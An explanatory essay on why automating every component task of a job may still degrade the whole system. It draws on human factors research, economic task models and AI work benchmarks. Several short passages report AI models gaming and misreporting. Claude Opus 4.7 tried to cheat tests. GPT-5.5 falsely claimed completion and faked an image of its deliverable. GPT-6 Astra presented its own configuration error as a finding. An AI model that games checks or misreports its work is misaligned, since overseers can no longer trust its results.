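# Can automation that beats people at every task still do worse as a whole system?

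## Why would being better at every task seem to guarantee a better whole?

Engineers and managers who plan to automate a job usually split it into tasks, compare how well a person and a machine perform each one, and give the machine the tasks it does better. If the machine does better at all of them, it seems to follow that replacing the person will improve the overall result. This inference is often right, but it depends on several assumptions that people rarely write down. When one of them fails, a machine that beats people at every task can still make the whole system worse. Whether the inference holds has become a pressing question because artificial intelligence (AI) now outperforms people at a fast-growing number of tasks.

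An air traffic controller's critical tasks are sizing up displays, exchanging messages, making decisions and issuing directions, according to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report for the American board then planning new air traffic equipment. The work can be divided more finely. A controller handling arrivals at a busy airport estimates when each aircraft will arrive, picks a landing order, adjusts speeds and flight paths so that the aircraft reach the runway one at a time, keeps them apart until then, and checks that the pilots have understood.

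Suppose a machine beats a good controller at every task on that list. Its estimates are closer, its landing orders waste less runway time, and it catches more of the instructions that pilots mishear. If an airport leaves any of these tasks to the controller, that task will be done worse than it could be. And if the job consists only of these tasks, there seems to be no way for the machine to make the whole system worse. According to this task-by-task argument, a machine that is better at every component task must improve the whole system. Examples of the machine's mistakes don't refute the argument, because it requires only that the machine do better than the person at every task, not that the machine be perfect.

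In ordinary speech, people blur the differences between a component task, a role and a whole system, which the argument needs to keep separate. A component task is one piece of a job that is described and measured separately, such as estimating an arrival time. A role is everything a person in a post does, including work that no task list records, such as when a controller hears that a pilot sounds rattled and gives that aircraft more room. The whole system is all the people, machines, rules and surroundings that produce the result that matters, which here is aircraft landing safely and without much delay. It includes pilots, radar, neighbouring controllers and the runway. The tests measure component tasks, but the decision is about a role, and the whole system produces the result.

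### Where the habit comes from

The 1951 report also contains the best-known comparison of people and machines. Fitts and colleagues concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at five: responding quickly and with force, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

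Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, explains why engineers like such lists. They want clear and preferably quantitative design rules, their training teaches them to remove variability from a system, and many control engineers regard the operator as a disturbance to eliminate. A table with one column for people and one for machines seems to justify removing the operator.

Fitts's team cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and in 1962 Fitts himself called the list trivial and somewhat misleading. The caveat mattered a great deal, because machines now recognise patterns and reason inductively, and the column of things humans do better keeps getting shorter. Anyone who reads the list as a rule ("give each function to whichever does it better") will hand the entire role to machines once that column is empty, which is the task-by-task argument.

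Economists use the same unit, the task, for a different purpose. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, could affect at least 10% of tasks for around 80% of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. Those figures reflect the technology of 2023, but the method is what matters here. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks and scores it by the share that the software affects. This score measures exposure, which includes tasks that a worker merely finishes faster with help. A reader who concludes that a machine should do a job because all its tasks are exposed is unknowingly adding the task-by-task argument.

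Some plans for AI research rely on the same step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises one such plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Under this plan, developers give AI agents primary responsibility for the research once the agents outperform humans at all the relevant tasks.

### What the argument takes for granted

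The argument needs five assumptions.

1. The task list is complete. Nothing that the person did outside the list mattered to the result.
2. Test results hold in real use. A machine that wins on the test also wins on the job, bad days included.
3. The whole improves, or at least gets no worse, whenever a part improves.
4. The machine's errors are no more correlated, costly or hard to repair than the person's. (Correlated errors are errors that tend to occur together, as when every copy of a program fails on the same morning.)
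5. The people and surroundings stay the same. Pilots, neighbouring controllers and traffic behave after the change as they did before it.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows by a short proof. Let $h_i$ be the person's average performance on task $i$ and $m_i$ the machine's. Averages omit details such as which errors happen together and how much harm each one does, so let $c_H$ and $c_M$ be the person's and the machine's patterns of error. Let $e$ be the surroundings. Because the list is complete, the overall result is some function $F$ of these quantities alone.

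Start with the person in the post and swap in the machine's performance one task at a time. Each swap improves a part, because the test results hold in use, and no improvement in a part makes the whole worse. After the last task, swap the person's pattern of errors for the machine's, which by assumption does no harm. The surroundings have not moved. So:

$$F(h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n, c_H, e) \le F(m_1, h_2, \dots, h_n, c_H, e) \le \dots \le F(m_1, \dots, m_n, c_H, e) \le F(m_1, \dots, m_n, c_M, e)$$

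The left end is the system with the person and the right end is the system with the machine. The proof doesn't depend on what the job is, so there isn't much point in arguing about the logic. The dispute is over how often the five assumptions hold.

If an assumption is false, a better whole is no longer guaranteed, but that doesn't mean the person should stay. A machine that is far enough ahead on the listed tasks can still improve the whole system even when the list leaves something out.

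### Can a better part make a worse whole?

The assumption that better parts make a better whole sounds like a truism. It is false for some quite ordinary systems.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which several machine-learning models feed one another. They point out that in traditional software, an engineer who improves a well-designed module can count on the whole program improving. Machine-learned modules have no exact specification of what they do, and each comes to depend on the quirks of the others. The researchers tested a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras and another uses those estimates to find cars. They replaced the distance model with one that lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the car detector to suit it. The detector's average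 precision, a standard score out of 100, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new distance model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are fairly far away.

The same swap hurt one of their pedestrian detectors much more, cutting its score from 34.42 to 27.64, but for a different reason. The detector had been trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier images of distant ones seem to have made it worse at detecting nearby ones, which were the only ones the test counted. When the researchers trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the better distance model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. So the loss from improving one part can sometimes be reversed by adapting the rest of the system to it.

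Wu and colleagues also illustrate the mechanism with an artificial case in which two models make opposite errors and a third has learned to get the right answer from their combined outputs. If a model that never errs replaces one of the first two, the third loses the information it relied on.

Other researchers had reached the same conclusion earlier. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found, while troubleshooting a program that captions pictures, that better output from the components did not guarantee a better system (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), quoted on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, made the more general point that optimising each subsystem does not typically optimise the whole.

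These cases show that better parts don't guarantee a better whole, though none of them compares a person with a machine, and the loss in car detection was only about one point. In some kinds of work, better parts do guarantee a better whole because of how the tasks combine. In O-ring production, for example, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the product, but doing a task better never makes the product worse.

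### Tests, bad days and a changed workplace

Rankings can also change between the test and the job. Fitts and colleagues wanted engineers to test systems until they broke down, because one system may do slightly better than another in light traffic and then collapse under a heavy load that the other survives. They gave the example of automatic telephone exchanges, which had failed completely in disasters when, according to informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. They admitted that the evidence was sketchy and asked for a study of the records from wartime, floods and power failures. Still, the example shows how an automatic exchange could outperform human operators in every test under normal load and then do worse in a disaster, when people most need the telephone.

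Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, dispute the idea that everything around the machine stays the same. They argue that methods that divide work by asking who does what treat the machine as a substitute for the person. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather designers asked how people and machines can work well together.

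Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give an example from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods. Hospitals had introduced new technology for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before every operation, the staff had to plug in the cables, label the channels, zero the sensors and call up one particular screen so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff worked out this procedure themselves, and it was new work that the technology had created.

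Sometimes the physical surroundings change instead. Cummings describes driverless mining trucks that repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts into the road, which vehicles with human drivers then have trouble getting through. Engineers have to program some variation into the trucks to prevent the ruts. The trucks are better than human drivers at the component task of holding a precise line. But human drivers presumably spread the wear across the road by being a bit sloppy, and no one would have thought to list that as a task.

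Dekker and Woods overreach if they mean that comparing people with machines is useless. Somebody still has to decide whether a person or a machine keeps the aircraft apart, and asking "how do we make them get along?" doesn't settle that. Their objection mostly still applies when a machine takes over a role completely and has no human colleague left, because an automatic control tower would still deal with pilots, airlines and maintenance crews, who would all adjust to it. But nobody can predict from the objection alone whether those adjustments would help or hurt. Pilots might grow careless, or they might fly better because the instructions had become more predictable.

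### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that AI should take over some role often have one of two objections in mind. The first is that today's AI is worse than its test scores suggest, and there is evidence for this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on two models from the first half of 2026, both of which now have successors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. But this objection disputes the premise of the task-by-task argument, since it claims that the machine is not yet better at each task, and a better model could resolve it.

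The second claim is that even a machine that is better at each task in real use could do worse overall. Better scores don't rule this out. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from research. Ten papers might each give some reason to think a new AI system is safe, and each might be correct within its stated uncertainty. If all ten rest on the same unproved assumption, a reader who counts them as ten independent reasons will be far too confident. Checking the papers one at a time won't reveal the error, because it lies in how they are combined.

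The two claims need different evidence. More realistic tests of the machine can settle the first. To settle the second, somebody has to run the whole system once with the person and once with the machine, and compare the results.

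## What do economic models say when tasks depend on each other?

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because a launch in cold weather made its O-rings, a set of rubber seals, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) named a theory of production after those seals. In much ordinary work, too, a mistake in one task can ruin good work on all the others. A company can design, build and account for a product superbly and still fail because its marketing is bad.

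### When qualities multiply

Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ sets how strongly output responds to capital, and $B$ is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made a mistake. The product of the $q_i$ is the part that matters for automation. Each $q_i$ is the quality of one task, meaning the average share of its full value that the good keeps after the worker has done that task. A quality of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the good, or one who takes 5% off its value every time.

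If a product needs five tasks and people do each one at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, of its full value. If a machine does each one at 0.97, the product keeps about 0.86, so a gain of two points on each task adds more than eight points to the product's value.

Multiplication also makes improving one task more valuable when the others go well. Raising one task from 0.95 to 0.97 adds 0.016 to the total if the other four are at 0.95, but less than 0.003 if they are at 0.6. Kremer uses this to explain why the best workers end up working with each other. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor applied the same reasoning to machines. He argued that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

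Kremer also considers work done in stages, where a late mistake destroys more than an early one because more work has already gone into the product. The best workers therefore belong at the end. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if their work was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A machine's small lead at the last stage can therefore be worth more than a larger lead at the first, and a list of test scores would not show this.

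These models don't overturn the task-by-task argument, because in them doing one task better never makes the product worse. O-ring production, often cited as a reason to keep people in a job, by itself strengthens the case for using a machine that beats people at every task, so something else would have to make the whole system do worse.

One possible cause is how mistakes are distributed across products. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that one person does all five tasks, gets each one right 95% of the time, and makes all the mistakes on the same few items, perhaps on bad days. Then 95% of the products are perfect. A machine that gets each task right 97% of the time, but makes its mistakes at random, produces only 86% perfect products, so it does worse overall despite being better at every task. No one's mistakes cluster that perfectly, but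 even partial clustering would narrow the machine's lead. Clustering helps here because a single mistake spoils the product. People usually worry about correlated errors because they do harm when workers or machines are supposed to back each other up.

### Fewer tasks, more time for each

In Kremer's model a worker's quality is fixed. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, keep the multiplication but let quality depend on the time spent on each task. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks of a job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

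The arithmetic is short, and a blog post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through it. Say the worker has $h$ hours for $n$ tasks, and each hour on a task adds $a$ to its quality. Spread evenly, the hours give each task a quality of $ah/n$. If a machine with quality $\theta$ takes over $k$ of the tasks, the worker has $h/(n-k)$ hours for each one left, and output changes as follows:

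$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n \;\longrightarrow\; \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Automating a task can raise output even when the machine does it much worse than the person did. In a job of five tasks, automating one raises output as long as the machine's quality is at least 41% of the person's.

Now suppose that the machine is 20% better than the person was at every one of the five tasks. The formula gives these results, with the output of the person working alone set to 1:

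| Tasks done by the machine | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 |

Full automation outperforms a person working alone, as the task-by-task argument predicts, but it does far worse than leaving the person one or two tasks. Automating the last task cuts output by about three-quarters, even though the machine beat the person at that task in the original comparison. That comparison measured someone doing all five tasks, but the machine is now replacing someone who does only one. For automating the last task to be worthwhile, the machine would have to be five times as good at it as the person was when doing all five.

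That "five times" comes from assuming that quality rises in proportion to time, and I wouldn't expect it in a real office.

A lawyer with five times as long to think about strategy won't come up with one five times as good, and someone who already gets a task right 95% of the time has little room to improve. The focus mechanism is therefore strong only where people are short of time. Even so, anyone deciding whether to automate the last task should test the machine against a person who has only that task to do.

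The table also shows why firms might adopt automation in bundles. Suppose that renting the machine costs 2.5 per task on the same scale as output. Automating one task adds only 1.9 to output, so it loses money. Automating three adds 9.8 and costs 7.5, so it makes a profit. A firm that tries tools one at a time would reject the first and never automate all three. Gans and Goldfarb find that adoption can jump in this way even when the machines improve smoothly.

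They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks workers still do multiply a larger total. They argue that, for the same reason, exposure scores, which add up the tasks a machine could affect, overstate how many people will lose their jobs when tasks are linked. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two jobs with the same average exposure can have very different prospects, depending on whether the exposed tasks are peripheral or limit the quality of the whole.

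But firms care about wages as well as output. aleximas points out that if automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has much more reason to pay when that task is the only one left, because it can then stop employing the worker. In the table, going from four automated tasks to all five makes the output much worse, but a firm could still profit from it if the wage were high enough. A reader of the post concluded that people in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

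Gans and Goldfarb's results are theoretical, but some history fits them. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies the American telephone company AT&T, which took decades to replace its switchboard operators. Automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. The case suggests that a single task can hold up automation if it interacts with many others.

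### The cost of hand-offs and checks

Linked tasks can also favour the machine. In the standard task model, which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo review in *Tasks at Work* (2024), each task goes to whichever kind of worker or machine has the advantage in it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues object in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) that this model leaves out the order of the work. In their model, work is a sequence of steps, which correspond to component tasks, and the firm has nothing to sell until every step is finished.

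A person can do a step by hand, which takes a time $t^M$. Or AI can attempt it while a person writes the instructions and checks the result, which takes a time $t^A$ per attempt. If AI succeeds with probability $q$ and the person keeps trying until it does, the expected time is $t^A/q$. The third option is a chain, in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. A chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ takes an expected time of

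$$\frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \, q_{\ell+1} \cdots q_r}$$

A longer chain fails more often because every step has to succeed, but it needs only one check per attempt. Whether adding a step is worthwhile depends on the neighbouring steps as well as the step itself.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. To make it concrete, call the steps gathering data, choosing an analysis and drafting a report, and read the numbers as minutes:

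| Step | By hand | Per AI attempt | AI success rate | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choose analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, the person should gather the data and choose the analysis, and AI should draft the report, which takes 35.4 minutes. But the firm should instead have AI do all three steps, even though it is bad at choosing the analysis, and have the person check only the report. The expected time is then $4/(0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9)$, or 15.6 minutes.

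AI gathers data reliably, but the person needs 25 minutes to instruct it and check the result, which cancels the benefit. If the person then chooses the analysis, the work passes from AI to the person midway, and someone has to go through the data. Letting AI choose the analysis too saves time because nobody has to do this. Without the data step, the person should keep choosing the analysis, since having AI do just the last two steps as a chain would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for splitting them between the person and AI.

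However, the saving depends entirely on the final check. The chain succeeds only about 26% of the time, so the worker rejects roughly three reports for each one accepted. Demirer and colleagues assume that the worker recognises every failure, even in a step that nobody looked at, and that checking the report takes no longer when AI has also done the earlier steps. They note that the mechanism would still work if longer chains took modestly longer to check. Missed failures are a more serious problem. If the worker misses one in ten bad reports, more than a fifth of the accepted reports from the chain will be bad. The figure is about 1% when a person does the first two steps, which the model assumes they do faultlessly. A person working partway through the chain might also notice and correct odd data, a benefit the model leaves out.

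Links between tasks can justify less automation than judging each task separately would, for example when a person left with only one task does it very well. They can also justify more, for example when a person in the middle of a chain forces an extra check. Which effect is larger depends on the job.

The order of the steps can matter as much as their number. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the best arrangement uses no AI, and the work takes 28 units of time. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24. Because the steps are the same in both cases, a count of the tasks that AI could affect would give both jobs the same score.

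Small improvements in AI can also abruptly change how a firm divides work between people and AI. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI when a measure of AI quality is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives AI only the easier step. Above that, AI does both steps in a row, with no human check between them.

Passing work between people also takes time. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor wiping a blackboard. The professor's time is expensive, but finding someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture and explaining what to wipe would cost more than it saved. In their three-task example, giving each task to its own specialist results in a wage bill of 9 if hand-offs take no time and 18.5 if they do. In the second case, merging the first two jobs lowers the bill to 18.

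*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, another of Gans's 2026 papers, attributes the cost of hand-offs to lost context, because whoever receives unfinished work has to reconstruct what came before. In that model, a machine with standardised connections to the surrounding work tends to split a job up, while a machine that needs its operator's knowledge of the context can make the job broader. Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, because AI can reduce both the cost of hand-offs and the cost of employing one person with several skills.

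### Do real workflows look like this?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model on two datasets. The first was O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations. It lists roughly 18,000 tasks for more than 850 occupations but not the order in which people do them, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to supply the order. The second was a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, in an order that practitioners had recorded. To identify which tasks AI was doing, the researchers used Anthropic's records of what people ask its chatbot Claude to do, matched to O\*NET tasks. They then matched each step in the business catalogue to its nearest O\*NET task. This method is rough, and it gave only 4% of the steps an AI label, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

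If chains save effort, the steps that AI does should come in runs. They do, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business catalogue. Both averages were higher than the researchers got by shuffling the data at random 1,000 times.

The model also predicts that AI is more likely to do a step when it does an adjacent step. To test this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, 10,708 tasks in all. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the step immediately before or after. That is a large difference given that AI does only 13% of tasks, but part of it reflects differences between occupations, since some kinds of work suit AI throughout. With controls for the family of occupations or the type of activity, the difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points, and AI use two steps away no longer had a detectable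 association. The business catalogue had too few comparable steps for this test.

The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. If two jobs have the same share of steps that AI could help with, AI should do less in the one where those steps are more spread out. In the business catalogue, a one-standard-deviation increase in the scatter index was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI did. In O\*NET, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09 and were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues think the effect shows up where the order of steps is recorded rather than inferred. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but the business catalogue also has the rougher AI labels.

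The researchers stress that these are all associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring tasks often resemble each other, and people may use AI for both simply because it is good at that kind of task. The data also cover only where people use AI, so we can't tell from them whether the finished work was better or worse than it would have been if people had done more of it. A test of the task-by-task argument would need that comparison.

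### Why employ people who are worse at everything?

The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, provides a much older argument for keeping people in work alongside better machines. Econlib, an economics website, illustrates it with a master weaver who does everything better than an apprentice, including winding bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because each hour the master spends on them is an hour away from the loom. The master has an absolute advantage in both tasks, but the apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding bobbins, because the work the apprentice gives up is less valuable. The economics blog Noahpinion applies the principle to AI with the example of an investor who types faster than any secretary and still hires one.

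The argument depends on the better worker's time being scarce. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. People still earn wages in this model because their work frees computing power for other uses, but nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with computers. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Computers end up doing some of the work in every essential task, because the output of a task left entirely to people would stay fixed while everything else grew, holding back the whole economy.

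Comparative advantage is an argument about opportunity cost. An investor who hires a slower typist accepts slower typing to have more time for investing. This reasoning holds even if the investor never makes a typing mistake, so it has no bearing on whether a system without people would fail more often or more badly.

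## What does a list of tasks leave out?

All these economic models start from a finished list of tasks. In a real workplace somebody has to write the list, and the obvious sources are job descriptions, written procedures and whatever the firm already measures. Such a list covers work that happens every day and leaves a record. An air traffic controller's list will include spacing out arrivals, but probably not wondering why an aircraft hasn't called in when it should have.

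Even specialists expect to miss some tasks when they list the work in their own field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed more than sixty tasks involved in research at a leading AI company and asked readers to report any it had missed entirely.

Much of the work that a task list leaves out is dealing with things that go wrong. People notice when something is odd, repair others' errors, improvise when the procedure doesn't fit, and sometimes decide that nobody should do the task at all. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* draws examples from 30 case studies of AI at work. On one farm, a robot identified and cut down weeds among the lettuces while a helper walked behind it looking for signs of trouble. A university's software chose likely donors and wrote emails to them, but without news of a death in a donor's family, it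 might ask for money at a bad time.

Those cases date from about 2022, and some are now dated. One was an insurance program that couldn't determine whether an applicant was taking an anti-nausea drug because of chemotherapy or morning sickness. A current language model with the full medical record probably could. The fundraising case is less dated, because even a more intelligent program can't account for a death nobody has reported to it.

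The same problem affects ordinary office work. A researcher at Epoch AI went through some emails from the past year and asked why AI hadn't dealt with them. Often the AI lacked information, such as whether the researcher wanted a job on offer, or what two people had agreed in an earlier conversation. Part of what people bring to a role is the knowledge they gained by being present. A firm can supply some of this by giving the software access to calendars and notes, but somebody first has to realise which notes matter.

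### How reliable teams catch errors

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run high-risk systems with very low error rates. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises this research in *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019). He draws on a 1999 review in which Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified five practices that they believed were responsible for the low error rates.

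The first is a preoccupation with failure. Members assume the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They study near misses as well as failures, and if they haven't found a near miss lately, they suspect they aren't looking hard enough. They also distrust simple explanations, so they hire people with unusual training, rotate jobs and try to find faults in each other's conclusions. A small group monitors the whole operation and constantly checks whether known inputs explain what the system is doing. Teams practise improvising by combining familiar procedures in new ways. Finally, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly goes to the whole organisation in case somebody unexpected recognises it.

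Hardly any of these practices would show up in a comparison of task performance. On most days they produce nothing anyone could count, and someone who halts operations over a false alarm gets less done than someone who carries on. But the researchers studied organisations that were already reliable, so it's hard to know how much each practice contributes.

The practices don't require humans, at least in principle. Dietterich wants AI systems to watch for anomalies in their own behaviour and in the people around them, and to have the power to halt operations. But he argues in the AIhub article that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events, where it helped them catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all alarms. Officers at a public event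 can check each alarm before they act on it, but an officer with the same software in a body camera can't do that while facing somebody who may be armed. The software could therefore be safe at the event and unsafe in the body camera, even with the same error rate.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Recovery means noticing an error and repairing it before it does harm. A simple formula shows how much it can matter. Suppose a job has $n$ steps. On each step the worker makes an error with probability $p$, and repairs that error with probability $d$. An error therefore survives a step with probability $p(1-d)$, and the job succeeds if no errors survive:

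$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

Here is an example with 100 steps. The error and repair rates are invented.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors repaired | 95% | 40% |
| Steps with an error left after repairs | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Jobs that would succeed without any repairs | 13% | 61% |
| Jobs that succeed with repairs | 90% | 74% |

The machine makes a quarter as many errors as the person and would do far better if neither repaired any. The person does better overall because they repair a larger share of their errors. To match the person, the machine would have to repair 80% of its errors or make only about one error in 600 steps. The gap is larger in longer jobs. Over 1,000 steps, the person succeeds 37% of the time and the machine 5%.

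Whether this machine counts as better at every task depends on the test. If workers can check each step before handing it in, the test measures the errors left after repairs, and the person scores higher, 99.9% to 99.7%. The machine scores higher only if the test counts first attempts. Such a test can easily mislead a firm when repairs come late. For example, somebody at step 40 may notice that a figure from step 12 can't be right, and a test that scores each step separately won't record that repair.

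People also repair errors that aren't their own. Suppose that another worker's error arrives on a further 1% of steps, and that the person and the machine each catch these errors as often as they catch their own. The person now succeeds 86% of the time and the machine 40%. Even a machine that made no errors of its own would succeed only 55% of the time, because it would miss most of the errors that others made.

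For simplicity, the formula assumes that repairs take no time and never make things worse, and that serious errors are as easy to spot as trivial ones. A firm could raise $d$ by giving the machine a separate checker, but this would add hand-offs.

### Do language models repair their errors?

The formula also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which isn't always true of language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a long job that needed no planning. The models' accuracy on each step fell as the job went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors of its own, and using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Newer models trained to reason before they answer were much less affected.

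The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects, which are more like a job than adding up numbers is. The projects include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

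The 2025 models failed at nearly everything, often in ways that anyone who opened the files before sending them would have noticed. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of the failures involved incomplete work, such as videos that broke off early, and 17.6% involved technical problems, such as empty or corrupt files.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, described the same weakness in later models in a 2026 report, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically. The researchers therefore added a second agent, which inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back until the work passed or the money ran out. This improved the results, so an AI could find at least some of the errors that the first agent had left.

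AI checkers also miss a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to see whether it could replace human evaluators, and tuned it to match their overall pass rate on four older models. It then passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model of the room was malformed. To catch this, a judge would have to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, but today's agents are still weak at operating that kind of software.

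On the index, AI's success rates stay level or rise slightly as projects take people longer, although the researchers say that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, including coding. If errors simply piled up with every hour of work, success rates should fall. This result doesn't refute the recovery formula, because the hours a person needs are a poor guide to how many chances a machine has to go wrong. Models take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

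The best automation rate rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% by mid-2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the newest model and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new model questions and verifies its own work and flags results that don't reproduce. Better recovery from errors may therefore explain part of the increase, but the automation rate can't distinguish errors that a model fixed from errors it never made.

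A list of tasks also leaves out learning from past failures, which high-reliability organisations take very seriously. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models that repeatedly played a complex board game had shown little evidence of learning from experience as of July. Newer models have come out since.

### From tests to whole jobs

Even the projects in the Remote Labor Index leave out part of a freelancer's job. Scale Labs excluded work that requires direct contact with clients, so the index doesn't measure how well an AI finds out what a client really wants or talks a client out of a bad idea. Mollick (2026) describes a wider gap in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, since most jobs involve dealing with people and the physical world, and using a computer is just one task among many.

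In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The criteria they met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't show that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. If a person had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

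GPT-6 Astra failed to recover from a small mistake while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person could easily have set the limit too low, but most researchers who saw a fifth of their runs come back empty would check the settings before drawing any conclusion about the models.

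*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six models. None met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a bad sign for recovering from mistakes, since a worker who can't see that another version is better has little reason to revise.

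The blogger thezvi describes a similar gap in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complaining that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits Epoch's finding that a model can tie with another on benchmarks and still do much worse on real work.

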